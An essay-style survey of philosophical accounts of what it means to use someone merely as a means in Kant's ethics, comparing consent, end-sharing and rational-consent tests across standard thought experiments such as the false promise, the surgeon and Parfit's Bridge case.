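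Korsgaard raises a doubt about agreements of this kind. A patient can tell his doctor not to reveal that he is dying, even if he asks, but if he does ask, he can't be certain that her answer is true. Someone who agrees to be lied to without specifying the subject may well stop trusting the other person. But an agreement about birthdays is narrow enough to leave trust intact for the rest of the year. Lenders couldn't accept false promises in the same way, because they would stop believing borrowers. So O'Neill can tell the two cases apart only by asking what people could accept as a general practice, and the sister-in-law still has no chance to refuse this particular lie.

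Kahn admits that the appeal to fundamental maxims might seem sophistical, because it raises the question of when a deception really counts as one. He thinks the question is worth asking and that Kant asked it too. In his lectures on ethics, Kant said that a white lie is often "properly no lie", and that joking lies aren't immoral if nobody takes them to be true. The second remark doesn't apply to the husband, because his sister-in-law believes him.

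### People who can't answer

A collapsed jogger has no chance to refuse CPR. If her rescuer is using her, Kerstein's version of the test implies that he uses her merely as a means, a conclusion few people would accept. Kleingeld denies that he is using her.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein considers a natural repair, on which an agent uses another person merely as a means if her own conduct towards him is what prevents him from consenting. The rescuer didn't cause the jogger's collapse, so he passes the repaired test. The borrower still fails because he hides his plan, and the mugger because he threatens violence.

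Kerstein objects with a case in which one person knocks out a victim with a "date rape" drug. A second person, who had nothing to do with the drugging, finds the victim unconscious and sexually assaults him. The second person didn't make the victim unable to consent, so the assault doesn't meet the repaired test's condition for treating someone merely as a means. This doesn't refute the test, which states only a sufficient condition. But a test that doesn't cover such an assault is not much use, especially when the original version did.

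Korsgaard's article suggests a better way to separate the rescuer from the attacker. Her first version of the test requires the other person to have knowledge and power. In her second version, the other person can't assent to an action if the agent couldn't be doing it once they knew what he was trying to do and had the power to stop it. Korsgaard presents this as a reformulation, but it gives a different answer about the jogger. She has neither knowledge nor power, so by the first version she can't assent. Yet if she had both and let the rescuer continue, he would still be giving her CPR. The attacker is exploiting his victim's helplessness, which he couldn't do to someone who was able to stop him.

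This solution also depends on how we describe the act. If we say only that the attacker is seeking sex, his victim could in principle have agreed. We have to include the victim's helplessness in the description because the attacker's plan depends on it.

Kerstein's example of a taxi driver raises a related problem. A passenger hails a cab and asks to go to the airport. The passenger doesn't know that someone has hypnotised the driver into believing he can't turn down any of the passenger's requests. The driver therefore can't refuse, and so can't prevent the passenger from using him. But the passenger has done nothing wrong, and it seems absurd to say that he is using the driver merely as a means.

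In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn answers with a distinction from medical ethics. Whether consent is informed can depend on whether the doctor gave the patient enough information or on whether the patient has enough. The answers differ if the patient wasn't listening or already knew the facts. A test of possible consent can likewise apply to the agent's maxim or to the condition of the person he is using. The driver can't refuse, but a passenger who would look for another cab if the driver objected is acting on a maxim that leaves room for refusal. Kahn says that O'Neill and Korsgaard are both concerned with the agent's side, so the example is not a counterexample to their views.

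This is convincing for O'Neill, whose test is explicitly about maxims. It also shows that Kerstein's simplification wasn't harmless. The jogger can't answer anyone, but she could agree to a maxim of reviving people who have stopped breathing. The second attacker fails on the agent's side as well, because his maxim is to take advantage of someone who can't resist.

Kahn's answer fits only part of what Korsgaard wrote. Her reformulation concerns what the agent is trying to do, but her original condition requires the other person to have knowledge and power. The hypnotised driver knows where he is going but has no power to refuse, so his case fails that condition whatever the passenger intends.

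### Lies and force in a good cause

Looking at the agent's side doesn't help when the agent lies. In an example Kerstein takes from Parfit, a criminal named Brown will kill an innocent witness unless he believes a certain falsehood. Someone who wants to save her tells her the falsehood, knowing that she will pass it on to Brown. He can't tell her the plan, because she would be unconvincing if she knew the truth. He uses her to deceive Brown and deliberately leaves her no chance to refuse. Under both the original test and the repaired version, he treats her merely as a means, because his lie makes her consent impossible.

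Force raises the same difficulty. In another of Kerstein's cases, two muggers attack a man, who escapes by shoving one of them into the other. He uses the mugger he shoves, and the mugger can't prevent this by objecting.

Kahn's 2014 article defends the test against objections of this sort from Pallikkathayil. He argues that O'Neill's critics have misread her, because she never condemned all deception and force. Korsgaard does condemn all of it, he says, but she can explain why this position is acceptable.

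On O'Neill's behalf, Kahn says that people who defend themselves aren't acting on a fundamental maxim of force. This is unpersuasive by itself, because a mugger could also say that he wants money and force is only his way of getting it. Kahn's other suggestion is stronger. O'Neill holds that genuine consent depends on background conditions, and the freedom to defend oneself is plausibly one of them, since people who could never resist an attack would have little power to refuse anything. (Kahn says much the same about law enforcement.) But this argument permits using the mugger in a way he can't refuse, on the grounds that doing so protects everyone else's ability to refuse. The test then no longer depends only on whether the person being used has a chance to refuse.

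Korsgaard's answer comes from her discussion of Kant's example of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. She argues that the universal-law test permits a lie here. The murderer is hiding his purpose and assumes that the householder doesn't know who he is, so he would believe the lie even if everyone in the householder's position told it. The Formula of Humanity, however, forbids all lies. To reconcile the two results, Korsgaard borrows John Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which sets out how people should act if everyone did what they should and conditions were favourable, and non-ideal theory, which deals with injustice and misfortune. On her proposal, the Formula of Humanity sets the standard for ideal conditions and becomes a goal to work towards when people face evil. The universal-law test sets the minimum that they must respect in all circumstances.

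Pallikkathayil objects that this undermines the formula's status as a principle of practical reason. Kahn replies that if she means only that the formula no longer governs every situation, her point is true but uninteresting, because an ideal can be valuable without applying everywhere. That is a fair defence of Korsgaard's own theory, but the theory is harder to defend as a reading of Kant, who thought that the prohibition held without exception. Korsgaard acknowledges that she is modifying his view.

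Korsgaard's proposal could allow the lie to the witness, because Brown's threat makes the circumstances evil. But it would need further argument, since Korsgaard says that the murderer puts himself in a "morally unprotected position" by deceiving the householder first, and the witness has deceived nobody. Even if the lie is permissible, her test still implies that the rescuer treats the witness merely as a means, which Parfit's example makes hard to believe.

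The surprise party is a harder case for Korsgaard, because nobody in it is evil. Kahn argues that a counterexample to a principle of ideal theory must be possible in an ideal world, and uses this requirement against Pallikkathayil's example of a pedestrian who objects to being looked at. The surprise party meets the requirement, because people with good wills would still celebrate birthdays and some would still be bad at keeping secrets. Korsgaard might accept that the husband's lie is a small wrong, since she takes Kant's ideal of openness to rule out even embellishing an anecdote to get the reaction one wants. Readers who find that ideal attractive may agree with her about the party, but others will think her test wrongly condemns the lie.

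Kerstein suggests that the lies to the sister-in-law and the witness seem innocent because both women could share the liar's immediate aim. In the first case the aim is to keep the wife unsuspecting, and in the second it is to make Brown believe a falsehood. If this explanation is right, using someone who has no chance to refuse isn't wrong for that reason alone.

### People who could refuse but don't

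The test gives the right result for competition. It implies that a player who tries to win does not treat her opponent merely as a means, because the opponent knows what she is trying to do and can withdraw from the tournament. This is true however much the opponent wants to win.

For the same reason, however, the test doesn't condemn the rich man who offers to pay for the children's schooling if their mother becomes his slave. She understands the offer and can turn it down. O'Neill might say that the mother's poverty leaves her without a genuine choice. O'Neill makes a similar point about prostitution, where an agreement may look free until one considers the surrounding pimping, social ostracism and dependence. But she adds that "it may not be the client who coerces". The rich man didn't cause the mother's poverty either. The mother's lack of alternatives may show that her consent isn't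 genuine, but we would need a further argument to show that he is the one who uses her merely as a means.

Kahn later concluded that cases of willing submission count against possible consent as a reading of Kant. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, he points out that Kant condemns servility, and that a servile person might agree to almost anything. If such a person can be treated merely as a means, people can consent to being treated this way. He therefore rejected the reading he had defended in 2014, when he had already noted that it couldn't account for duties to oneself.

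Servility is a bigger problem for O'Neill's version of the test than for Kerstein's. On Kerstein's version, it is only wrong to use someone if she can't refuse, so a servile person who could refuse isn't a counterexample. O'Neill's sentence about maxims that the other person can't adopt is meant to explain what it is to use someone merely as a means. If a servile person can accept a maxim of exploiting her, then either nobody who acts on it uses her merely as a means, or O'Neill's account is incomplete.

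## Sharing the end: whether the other person could adopt the agent's purpose

Kant complains that the lender cannot agree to the borrower's conduct and cannot "contain" the borrower's end. Tests of possible consent develop the first complaint. Under other tests, based on the second, we check whether the person being used could make the user's purpose her own.

Two people share an end, as Kerstein explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if both are trying to bring it about or have chosen to try. Approving of someone's plans isn't enough. But people often use each other innocently without sharing ends in this sense. A waiter, for example, may not care whether a customer enjoys her dinner. The tests therefore ask only whether the other person could share the end. Kleingeld quotes Korsgaard as saying that the problem is that something makes it impossible for the other person to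 have the end, not that she "does not happen to have the same end I do."

In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn doubts that mere use can be defined by whether the other person could share the agent's end. In discussing robbery and assault, Kant says that people valued as ends must be able to contain the end of the action. Kahn infers that if someone can contain the end of an action, the action treats her as an end and so satisfies the whole Formula of Humanity. But people can violate the formula without using anyone merely as a means, as the man who refuses to help does. Kahn therefore concludes that inability to contain the end matches the wider fault of failing to treat people as ends, rather than the narrower fault of using them merely as means. He thinks only a consent condition could match the prohibition on mere use, though he goes on to reject consent conditions too.

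This argument is weaker than it looks, because an end-sharing test can be limited to people whom somebody is using, and the man who refuses to help uses nobody. Kant also mentions the end first and assent only afterwards, as part of the reason. So a test based on ends fits Kant's text at least as well as a test based on consent, and it doesn't depend on how we translate *einstimmen*.

### Which end the other person must be able to share

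People usually have several ends when they use someone, each for the sake of the next. In Kerstein's example, a violinist uses another person to improve her playing, so that she can earn a good living in an orchestra and put her little sisters through college. Her proximate end, the one she aims to bring about directly by using the person, is better playing, and her ultimate end is her sisters' education.

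A test based on ultimate ends would excuse almost anyone with a good cause. The borrower might want the money for cancer research, and the lender might want a cure as much as he does. The surgeon who kills one patient for his organs wants five others to live, and the patient may well have wanted that too. Kerstein therefore asks about proximate ends, which are much more closely tied to the use itself, such as the surgeon's end of obtaining the patient's organs.

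The borrower's proximate end is less clear. Kerstein says it is presumably to get money from the lender without ever paying it back. In Kant's statement of the maxim, however, the borrower only knows that he will never repay. He may not be aiming at that, and a desperate man might wish he could repay. If his end is just to have some money today, honest borrowers have the same end, and lenders share it whenever they make a loan. Whether this matters depends on what "cannot" means, and Kerstein sets out three ways of understanding it.

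### Logical impossibility

According to Kerstein, Thomas Hill takes the impossibility of sharing the end to be logical. A lender expects repayment, so if he shared the borrower's end of keeping the money for good, he would be making a gift rather than a loan.

Kerstein objects that a lender can believe he will be repaid and still hope that he won't be. Suppose he dislikes the borrower and would love to see her disgraced. He expects her to repay him, but he knows that failing to do so would ruin her reputation, and he would gladly lose the money for that. When he makes the loan, he seems to share her end. Kerstein's definition of sharing requires that he be trying to bring that end about, and he can be doing so without expecting to succeed, just as people who buy lottery tickets try to win without expecting to.

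Lina Papadaki replied in 2016 that lending takes more than a belief, because a lender must also want and hope for repayment. On her view, the spiteful man isn't making a loan, so the impossibility stands. This is hard to accept, because a pawnbroker who lends money against a gold watch may hope that its owner never comes back, since the watch is worth more than the debt. He has still made a loan, and the owner can insist on having the watch back when she pays.

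Even if Papadaki were right about loans, the test wouldn't show that a mugger treats his victim merely as a means. The concept of handing over $100 at gunpoint doesn't require the victim to want the mugger not to have it. Kerstein imagines a passer-by who has been planning to give $100 to a particular loiterer. The loiterer threatens her with a gun, and she hands over the money without recognising him. She shares his end of having her $100, even though he is mugging her. This is unlikely but logically possible, and on Hill's reading that is enough to show that a victim can share the end.

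The victim cannot share the mugger's end if we describe it as getting her money against her will, but then the test would also condemn a comedian who imitates an unwilling politician.

The test states only a sufficient condition, so a mugging that it doesn't cover is not a counterexample. As a reading of Kant, though, it reverses his ordering of the cases. Kant says the conflict is more obvious in attacks on freedom and property than in the false promise. If the impossibility comes from the concept of a loan, the false promise should be the clear case and robbery the doubtful one.

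### Taking away the choice

Korsgaard understands "cannot" differently. On her reading, the lender cannot share the borrower's end because the borrower's behaviour prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to it. The lie hides the end, and the lender cannot choose to support an end he doesn't know about. A mugger also takes away his victim's choice, but by force rather than concealment. This version therefore covers the attacks on freedom and property that the logical version misses.

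It also comes very close to possible consent, since both depend on whether the person had a say, so it has some of the same trouble with innocent secrets. In an example from Kerstein's 2013 book, *How to Treat Persons*, some young men hiking in the Rocky Mountains for the first time are without water late in the afternoon and unsure of the way down. They spot a hiker they had earlier seen parking in the same area below, and follow him down. They could tell him what they are doing, but they are embarrassed to depend on him, so they make sure he doesn't notice them.

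The young men are using the hiker's knowledge of the mountain, and by keeping out of sight they prevent him from choosing whether to help. The test implies that they treat him merely as a means. But most people would think they are a little foolish and do him no wrong.

The test also gives a strange result for the pedestrians' coats. Someone who glances out of the window to see what people are wearing hasn't prevented anybody from choosing anything. But if she is shy and looks from behind a curtain, she has concealed what she is doing, and on this test she now seems to be treating the pedestrians merely as means. It is hard to believe that the curtain makes that much difference.

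Papadaki proposes an amendment to deal with the hikers. The other person cannot share the end if the agent's behaviour prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it and he has a right not to be prevented from choosing. If the hiker has no right to decide whether strangers may follow him down a mountain, the young men don't treat him merely as a means.

The amendment matters because whether secrecy wrongs someone depends partly on what that person is entitled to decide. Suppose the young men were lost in a city at night and secretly followed a woman walking home alone, because she seemed to know the way to the station. Their purpose would be just as harmless, but many people would think she had a claim not to be followed.

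But the test doesn't determine what she is entitled to decide. Kerstein remarks that the amendment raises the question of when people have the right, and makes the account depend on a theory of rights in a way that Korsgaard and Kant may not have intended. Anyone who is sure that the hiker has no such right has already mostly decided the case. In a disputed case, such as the lie to the sister-in-law about the surprise party, people who disagree about whether she was wronged will probably disagree about her rights too.

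### Practical irrationality

On the remaining interpretation, the lender cannot share the borrower's end because doing so would be irrational, given what else he wants. Kerstein bases this on a principle from the *Groundwork* (4:413-418) that Hill calls "the hypothetical imperative". It requires anyone who wills an end either to will the necessary means that are in their power or to give up the end. Willing an end means setting it for oneself and trying to achieve it, not just wishing for it.

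Suppose someone has decided to buy a house now and knows she needs her savings for the down payment. If she also decides to give the savings to her niece, she violates the principle, because she is trying to buy the house while refusing to take a step she knows is necessary. She can resolve the conflict by keeping the savings, or by giving up on the house and making the gift. The principle allows either, because it rules out only willing an end while also willing something one knows will defeat it.

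This gives Kerstein a more exact test. An agent treats another person merely as a means if that person cannot share the proximate end that the agent is pursuing in using him. He cannot share it if two things are true:

- He has an end of his own that he couldn't pursue alongside the agent's end without violating the hypothetical imperative.
- He would be unwilling to give up his own end, even if he knew the likely effects of the agent's success.

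Kerstein applies the test to a doctor who plans to kill a healthy patient for his heart and lungs. The patient wants to attend his daughter's wedding. If he also willed that the doctor get his organs, he would be willing something that prevented him from attending. He could avoid the conflict by giving up the wedding. But if he wouldn't give it up, even knowing that he would die and other people would live, then he cannot share the doctor's end, and the doctor treats him merely as a means.

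The test also works for the false promise, because an ordinary lender wants his money back. It doesn't matter whether the borrower aims never to repay or merely expects not to, because the lender has to consider the likely effects of the borrower's success, including that the loan won't be repaid.

The test requires that the victim be unwilling to give up his own end because otherwise any conflict between two people's plans would make sharing an end impossible, and nobody could drop a plan to help someone else. But this requirement makes the verdict depend on the victim's priorities. If the patient is so altruistic that he would give up the wedding and his life for the others, he can share the doctor's end. The test then doesn't imply that the doctor treats him merely as a means if she kills him without asking, even though most people would think she ought to have asked.

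The passer-by who had been planning to give the loiterer $100 can also share his end while he points a gun at her, because losing the money doesn't defeat any of her ends. The rich uncle who would happily let his nephew keep a "loan" can share the nephew's end too.

Kant also expects the borrower to recognise the wrong immediately, but on this version of the test the borrower must first know something about the lender's other plans. That may not be a serious objection, since almost everyone who lends money wants it back and borrowers know this. Still, the test makes the wrong depend on the lender's household budget, which Kant never mentions.

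### Why fair competition is the hard case

The standard competitor case is a much bigger problem for the test, because the test appears to imply that an innocent person acts wrongly. Kerstein's 2009 article sets the case in a tennis tournament, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument step by step.

Suppose two players each want to be top player of the year, and there can't be a tie. The first player's proximate end is to win the title, and she uses her opponent because her plan involves defeating her. If the opponent willed that the first player win while still trying to win the title herself, she would be willing her own defeat, which the hypothetical imperative forbids. Nor would the opponent give up her ambition just because she knew what would follow if the first player succeeded. She therefore cannot share the first player's end, and the test implies that the first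 player treats her merely as a means, even if the first player plays fairly.

One possible reply is that the first player isn't using her opponent, since she would also win the title if the opponent failed to turn up. But some players want to beat a particular champion on court, which they can't do without the champion, and this ambition is no more sinister than wanting the title.

Another reply is to redescribe the end. Perhaps both players want a fair contest, an end they can share. Many players do want this, but others care only about the trophy, and they don't wrong anyone as long as they keep to the rules. Besides, if we may replace a player's immediate end with one the opponent can share, it isn't clear why we may not do the same for the surgeon, who also wants something his victim might support.

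Competition is hard for this test because the opponent and the transplant patient are alike in every respect the test considers. Both have an end that someone else's success would destroy, and both refuse to give it up. The obvious difference between them is consent, since the opponent entered the tournament freely and can withdraw, whereas the patient can't leave the operating table.

### Kerstein's combined test

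Possible-consent tests have the opposite weakness. They handle competition easily but have trouble with the surprise party and the lie that saves a witness. In both cases, the deceived woman could share the liar's immediate aim. Kerstein's 2009 article combines the two ideas into his Hybrid Account. On this account, an agent uses another person merely as a means if it is reasonable for her to believe that he can neither consent to her use of him nor share her end in using him. Kerstein adds an exception, mainly for self-defence.

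The table below applies the combined test, without the exception, to the eight standard cases, the surprise party and the hikers, assuming that the user knows the relevant facts. "Not shown" means that the test doesn't imply mere use. The user may still be treating the other person merely as a means, because the test states only a sufficient condition.

| Case | Can the person prevent the use by refusing? | Can the person share the end? | Used merely as a means? |
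|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | No | No | Yes |
| Mugging | No | No | Yes |
| Surgeon | No | No | Yes |
| Mother | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Jogger | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Competitor | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Coats | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Arrest | No | No | Yes, if the officer is using him |
| Surprise party | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Hikers | No | Yes | Not shown |

The combined test avoids most of the earlier counterexamples. The jogger can't refuse CPR, but she presumably wants to live. The pedestrians have no say in who looks at their coats, but a stranger staying warm doesn't interfere with anything they want. The hiker could share the young men's end of getting down safely. The combined test also covers the attacker who assaults a drugged victim, a case the repaired possible-consent test missed.

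The phrase "reasonable for her to believe" makes the test depend on what the agent has reason to think about the victim's situation, rather than on the situation itself. Kerstein explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a belief is reasonable, roughly, if it is justifiable given the person's context, including her upbringing and cognitive limitations. This deals with several odd cases. The passenger has no reason to suspect that someone has hypnotised his taxi driver, so he doesn't treat the driver merely as a means. The loiterer has no reason to think that the woman he is robbing meant to give him the money, so her secret generosity doesn't clear him of treating her merely as a means. The same goes for the nephew, provided that he doesn't know how indulgent his uncle is.

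But a standard that allows for upbringing can be too lenient. Imagine a slaveholder who knows that his slaves can't refuse to work, but whose family, church and schoolbooks have all taught him that slaves share their master's purposes and are content to serve him. If his upbringing makes that belief reasonable, he doesn't meet Kerstein's condition, which requires him to have reason to believe that they can't share his ends. Kerstein could say that such a belief is never reasonable for someone who sees how slaves live. That is plausible, but the standard of reasonableness would then have to be stricter than his explanation suggests.

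### The exception for self-defence

Without an exception, the combined test would imply that a man who escapes from two muggers by shoving one into the other treats the mugger he shoves merely as a means. That mugger can't prevent the shove by objecting, and he can't share his victim's end of getting away. Kerstein's exception depends on why the mugger can't share that end.

In a note, Kerstein states the exception strictly. It applies if what "rationally speaking, prevents the other from sharing the agent's end" is that the other person "is himself using (or has used or is about to use) someone". It must also be reasonable for the other person to believe that the person he uses can neither consent to the use nor share the end behind it. The person he uses may be the agent herself. The mugger fits this description. The only reason he can't share his victim's end of escaping is that he is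 trying to rob her, and he has every reason to know that she neither agrees to this nor shares his aim.

Kerstein's wording repeats the two conditions, which is cumbersome but avoids circularity. A simpler version would say that people may use someone who is using others merely as means, but the definition of mere use would then contain the phrase it is supposed to define. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he mentions a simpler exception for people who use someone to prevent mere use. That exception is also circular, and he says that even this would make accounts of mere use somewhat unwieldy.

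The exception also depends on a broad notion of using. Suppose two criminals are trying to kill a witness, and he escapes by shoving one into the other. Under Kerstein's 2009 definition, the criminals are using the witness. Under his narrower 2013 definition, they probably aren't, because they only want him out of the way. So if the 2009 exception is combined with the 2013 definition, the witness treats the criminal he shoves merely as a means, although a man who did the same to two muggers would not. Kerstein seems aware of the general problem. In *How to Treat Persons*, a related principle about dignity allows people to respond to someone who treats others "merely as an obstacle" as well as to someone who uses them. The exception to the combined test needs a similar addition.

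### Errors that remain

The exception doesn't apply to the arrest, because an escaped convict may not be using anyone. He can't prevent the arrest by objecting, and he can't share the end of being back in prison while trying to stay out of it. So if the officer is using him, as she seems to be when she arrests him to deter others, the test implies that she treats him merely as a means. Some Kantians may accept that conclusion about arrests meant to deter. But she might make a lawful arrest both to keep the public safe and to deter others, and it would be strange if the second purpose made it wrong.

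The test gives similarly wrong results in ordinary business. Suppose a baker reads the prices in a rival's shop window every morning and sets his own a little lower. The rival can't prevent this by objecting. She also can't share his end of winning her customers, since she is trying to keep them and doesn't intend to stop. If looking at pedestrians' coats is a way of using the pedestrians, reading the rival's prices is presumably a way of using her. The test then implies that the baker treats her merely as a means, and the exception doesn't apply, because she isn't mistreating anyone.

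Kerstein might answer that the rival accepted such uses by opening a shop, just as a tennis player accepts opposition by entering a tournament. But the player can withdraw from a match she doesn't want to play, whereas the rival would have to close her shop or hide her prices. If accepting the general practice counts as being able to consent, the combined test no longer depends on whether she could prevent this particular use. Otherwise, the baker is a counterexample. Kerstein could also argue that reading a price list doesn't count as using its owner because the list is too remote from her, but he would then need to explain which uses of people's belongings and information count as using the people themselves.

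The tennis player, the baker and the officer each frustrate somebody's end without wronging that person. The opponent wants the title, the rival wants her customers and the convict wants his freedom, but none of them has a claim that others must let them succeed, whereas the patient has a claim to keep his heart and lungs. Kerstein's condition treats all these ends alike, since it depends only on whether they conflict with the agent's end and whether the person would give them up.

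He does this deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites *How to Treat Persons* for a sufficient condition that seems not to depend on any moral concepts, and says that the implications of such accounts are often easier to work out than those of accounts that rely on disputed ideas about rights or dignity. The combined test supports him, because its implication about the baker is easy to see, even if it is unwelcome.

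A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that Kerstein raises significant doubts about the separate end-sharing and consent tests, but questions what he puts in their place. Some of his principles take several sentences to state, and the reviewer doubts that anyone could absorb them and use them when deciding what to do. Under the combined test with its exception, Kant's borrower must ask what he has reason to believe about the lender's ends and power to refuse, and then whether the lender is using somebody else who can neither agree nor share the lender's ends. For an ordinary false promise the answers are obvious, so the borrower could still reach the verdict quickly. But each added exception makes the test less like anything Kant expected him to think about.

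The reviewer suggests giving the conditions a more modest role. They could be what the philosopher Barbara Herman calls "rules of moral salience", which alert people to features of a situation they need to consider. On this view, the baker should notice that his rival can't refuse and doesn't share his aim, and then judge that he does her no wrong. This fits the cases better than a strict sufficient condition does, but it leaves the final verdict to the baker's judgment.

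### People who share ends too readily

Papadaki's 2016 article replies to Kerstein that there was no need to combine the tests, because his objections don't defeat either the end-sharing test or the possible-consent test. Her claims about what lending involves and about the hiker's rights are meant to defend the end-sharing test. Neither claim solves the problem of competition, though an appeal to rights might, since a player has no right to have her opponent let her win.

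Papadaki thinks the main problem with both tests is that they don't explain two of Kant's judgments. Kant holds that clients treat prostitutes merely as means and that servile people let others treat them this way. But a prostitute may know what the client wants and be free to turn him away. She can also share his end if it doesn't conflict with anything she is unwilling to give up.

Servility is even more of a problem for the end-sharing test than for the possible-consent test. A servile person's fault is partly that he takes on other people's purposes too easily. If an employer's plans conflict with his own, he drops his own, so no conflict remains to make sharing the employer's end irrational. He can therefore share almost any end, and the test implies that the more servile he is, the less likely anyone is to treat him merely as a means. Kant thinks the opposite. In a passage on servility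 quoted by Kahn, Kant writes that a person is not to be valued merely as a means to other people's ends, or even to his own.

The woman who becomes a rich man's slave to pay for her children's schooling isn't servile, but the test treats her the same way as a servile person. She has plans of her own but is willing to give them up for her children. Since she can also turn the offer down, the man's use of her passes both parts of Kerstein's combined test. Combining the tests can't help with cases like hers, because the combined test condemns only uses that both tests condemn.

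Kerstein can answer that he offers only a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways of using people merely as means. That protects his account from refutation, but it leaves unexplained some of the uses that Kant condemned. Papadaki proposes asking whether the person could agree without giving up an end that reason requires her to have. The hypothetical imperative can't be used to identify such an end, because it doesn't determine which of two conflicting ends a person ought to keep.

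## Rational consent: whether the other person would have good enough reason to agree

The mother who becomes a rich man's slave to pay for her children's schooling could have refused his offer, and she can share his end. If he still uses her merely as a means, this may be because she has good reason not to agree. Tests of rational consent develop this idea by focusing on whether the person being used would have good enough reason to agree, whatever she says or wants, and even if nobody asks her.

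"Good enough" reason to agree can mean sufficient reason or decisive reason. People have sufficient reason to agree if their reasons for agreeing are at least as strong as their reasons against it, in which case they can rationally agree. They have decisive reason to agree if refusing would be a mistake.

### Parfit's Consent Principle

The best-known version is the Consent Principle in Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), under which it is wrong to treat someone in a way she could not rationally agree to. Parfit had already defended almost the same principle in a set of lectures, *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002). *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (III)* (2011), a commentary on the book's drafts, gives a fuller wording, in which we suppose that the person knows the relevant facts and that we have given her the power to choose how we treat her.

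We suppose that she knows the facts, so her actual ignorance makes no difference to what she could rationally choose. If walnuts would kill someone, he has a reason to avoid them even if he doesn't know he is allergic. We also suppose that she has the power to choose, so her answer would settle what happens. Parfit calls this consent in the "act-affecting" sense, because people can also protest without changing anything.

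With these suppositions, the collapsed jogger is no longer a problem. If she knew that she had stopped breathing and could decide what the rescuer did, she would have good reason to let him continue. Lies told for a good cause also pass the test, such as the lie that saves the witness from Brown. The witness can't agree to the lie while it deceives her, but Parfit calls this kind of obstacle a "merely technical problem". If she could erase her memory of agreeing to the lie, she could agree to it and then believe it.

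Parfit thinks his principle captures part of what Kant means by treating people as ends, but he defines mere use separately, by the agent's attitude. Kleingeld sets out a definition of mere use based on rational consent, which she considers close to Parfit's reading of Kant. On this definition, one person uses another merely as a means if and only if she uses him in a way to which he could not rationally consent. This makes it a direct alternative to the definitions based on possible consent and end-sharing.

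### Reasons to refuse and chances to refuse

When people say "I cannot possibly consent to that", they usually mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse, not that nobody gave them the opportunity to consent. Parfit suggests reading Kant's remark about the lender in the same way. He contrasts this with the reading he finds in Korsgaard and O'Neill, which he turns into a Choice-Giving Principle: it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how we treat them.

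Parfit thinks this principle is clearly false. A man may marry the woman someone else loves, or advise a publisher against someone else's book, without giving that person a say. And if an act affects several people, at most one of them can have the final choice. In his main example, Earthquake, slowly collapsing wreckage has trapped two strangers. A rescuer can save either one stranger's life or the other's leg, and may save the life without asking the person who will lose the leg.

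These examples count against a general principle about how to treat people, but they show little about mere use, because the suitor, the adviser and the rescuer aren't using the people whose wishes they disregard. A possible-consent test limited to using people therefore doesn't apply to them. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* (2011), a commentary on the published chapter, likewise criticizes Parfit for unfairly compressing Korsgaard's and O'Neill's views. Parfit's better examples involve using someone whom the agent has to deceive for her own good.

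Parfit also appeals to Kant's text, which gives attacks on freedom and property as clearer cases than the false promise. The victims of such attacks often know exactly what is happening to them, but Parfit thinks they lack sufficient reason to agree to it. Korsgaard can explain these cases too, however, since someone facing a gun knows what is happening but has no power over it.

Parfit's other textual argument is stronger. Kant requires that the other person be able to contain the end of the action. Parfit argues that if we only had to let people choose, it wouldn't matter whether they could share our aims, so Kant must be concerned with whether they could rationally share them. This is some evidence against the choice-giving reading, although it supports an end-sharing test just as well. Parfit admits that the false promise fits Korsgaard's reading better, because the lender's immediate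 problem is that he doesn't know what the borrower is doing.

### Two kinds of reason

To apply the Consent Principle, we have to know what reasons people have. On one common theory, people have reason to do only what is good for themselves. On another, their reasons depend on what they want, much as in Kerstein's end-sharing test. Under either theory, the stranger who could lose a leg in Earthquake couldn't rationally agree to lose it, and the other stranger couldn't rationally agree to die. Whatever the rescuer did would then be wrong. Parfit concludes that anyone who accepts either theory must reject his principle.

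On Parfit's theory, our reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, which includes everyone's well-being as well as our own. We can judge an option impartially, counting everyone equally, or from our own point of view, giving more weight to ourselves and the people close to us. Both points of view give us reasons, but Parfit thinks we can compare the two kinds only roughly. So when one option would be impartially better and another would be better for us, we often have sufficient reason to choose either.

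In *On What Matters*, Parfit illustrates this with a man who can either save himself from an injury or save the life of a stranger in a distant country. Parfit thinks the man has sufficient reason to do either, whether the injury would be the loss of one finger or both legs.

The theory gives a definite answer in Earthquake. The stranger with the trapped leg could rationally choose to save his leg, which would be better for him, or the other stranger's life, which would be impartially better. But the other stranger, if she is young and can expect a good life, couldn't rationally choose to die to save his leg, because that would be worse both for her and impartially. Saving her life is the only option both could rationally accept, so that is what the rescuer ought to do.

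The principle is also demanding. Suppose someone can spend $200 on an evening out or give it to an aid agency that would use it to save a person from death or blindness. The person in need couldn't rationally agree to the evening out, so the principle seems to condemn it. Parfit considers an exception for burdens that are too great, but *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* criticises him for not explaining clearly what "too great" means. A test that applies only to using people avoids this difficulty, because someone who spends the money on an evening out isn't using the person she fails to help.

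### The bridge and the operating theatre

Parfit applies his principle to a harder case, Bridge. A runaway train is about to kill five people. A woman named White is standing on a bridge above the track. A bystander can open a trapdoor under her by remote control, so that she falls in front of the train and triggers its automatic brake. This would kill her but save the five.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the theory of reasons. Suppose White and each of the five would live another 40 years if they survived. White would lose 40 years, and the five would gain 200 in total. In the standard surgeon case, suppose the healthy patient would also lose 40 years, but each of the five recipients would gain only 20, or 100 in total.

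| What gives people reasons | White on the bridge | The surgeon's patient | Can the victim rationally consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | She loses 40 years and gains nothing. | He loses 40 years and gains nothing. | No. The victim must refuse. |
| Impartial benefit only | 200 years outweigh 40. | 100 years outweigh 40. | Yes. The victim must consent. |
| Parfit's mixed view | She may count her own years equally or more heavily. | He may count his own years equally or more heavily. | Yes. The victim may consent or refuse. |

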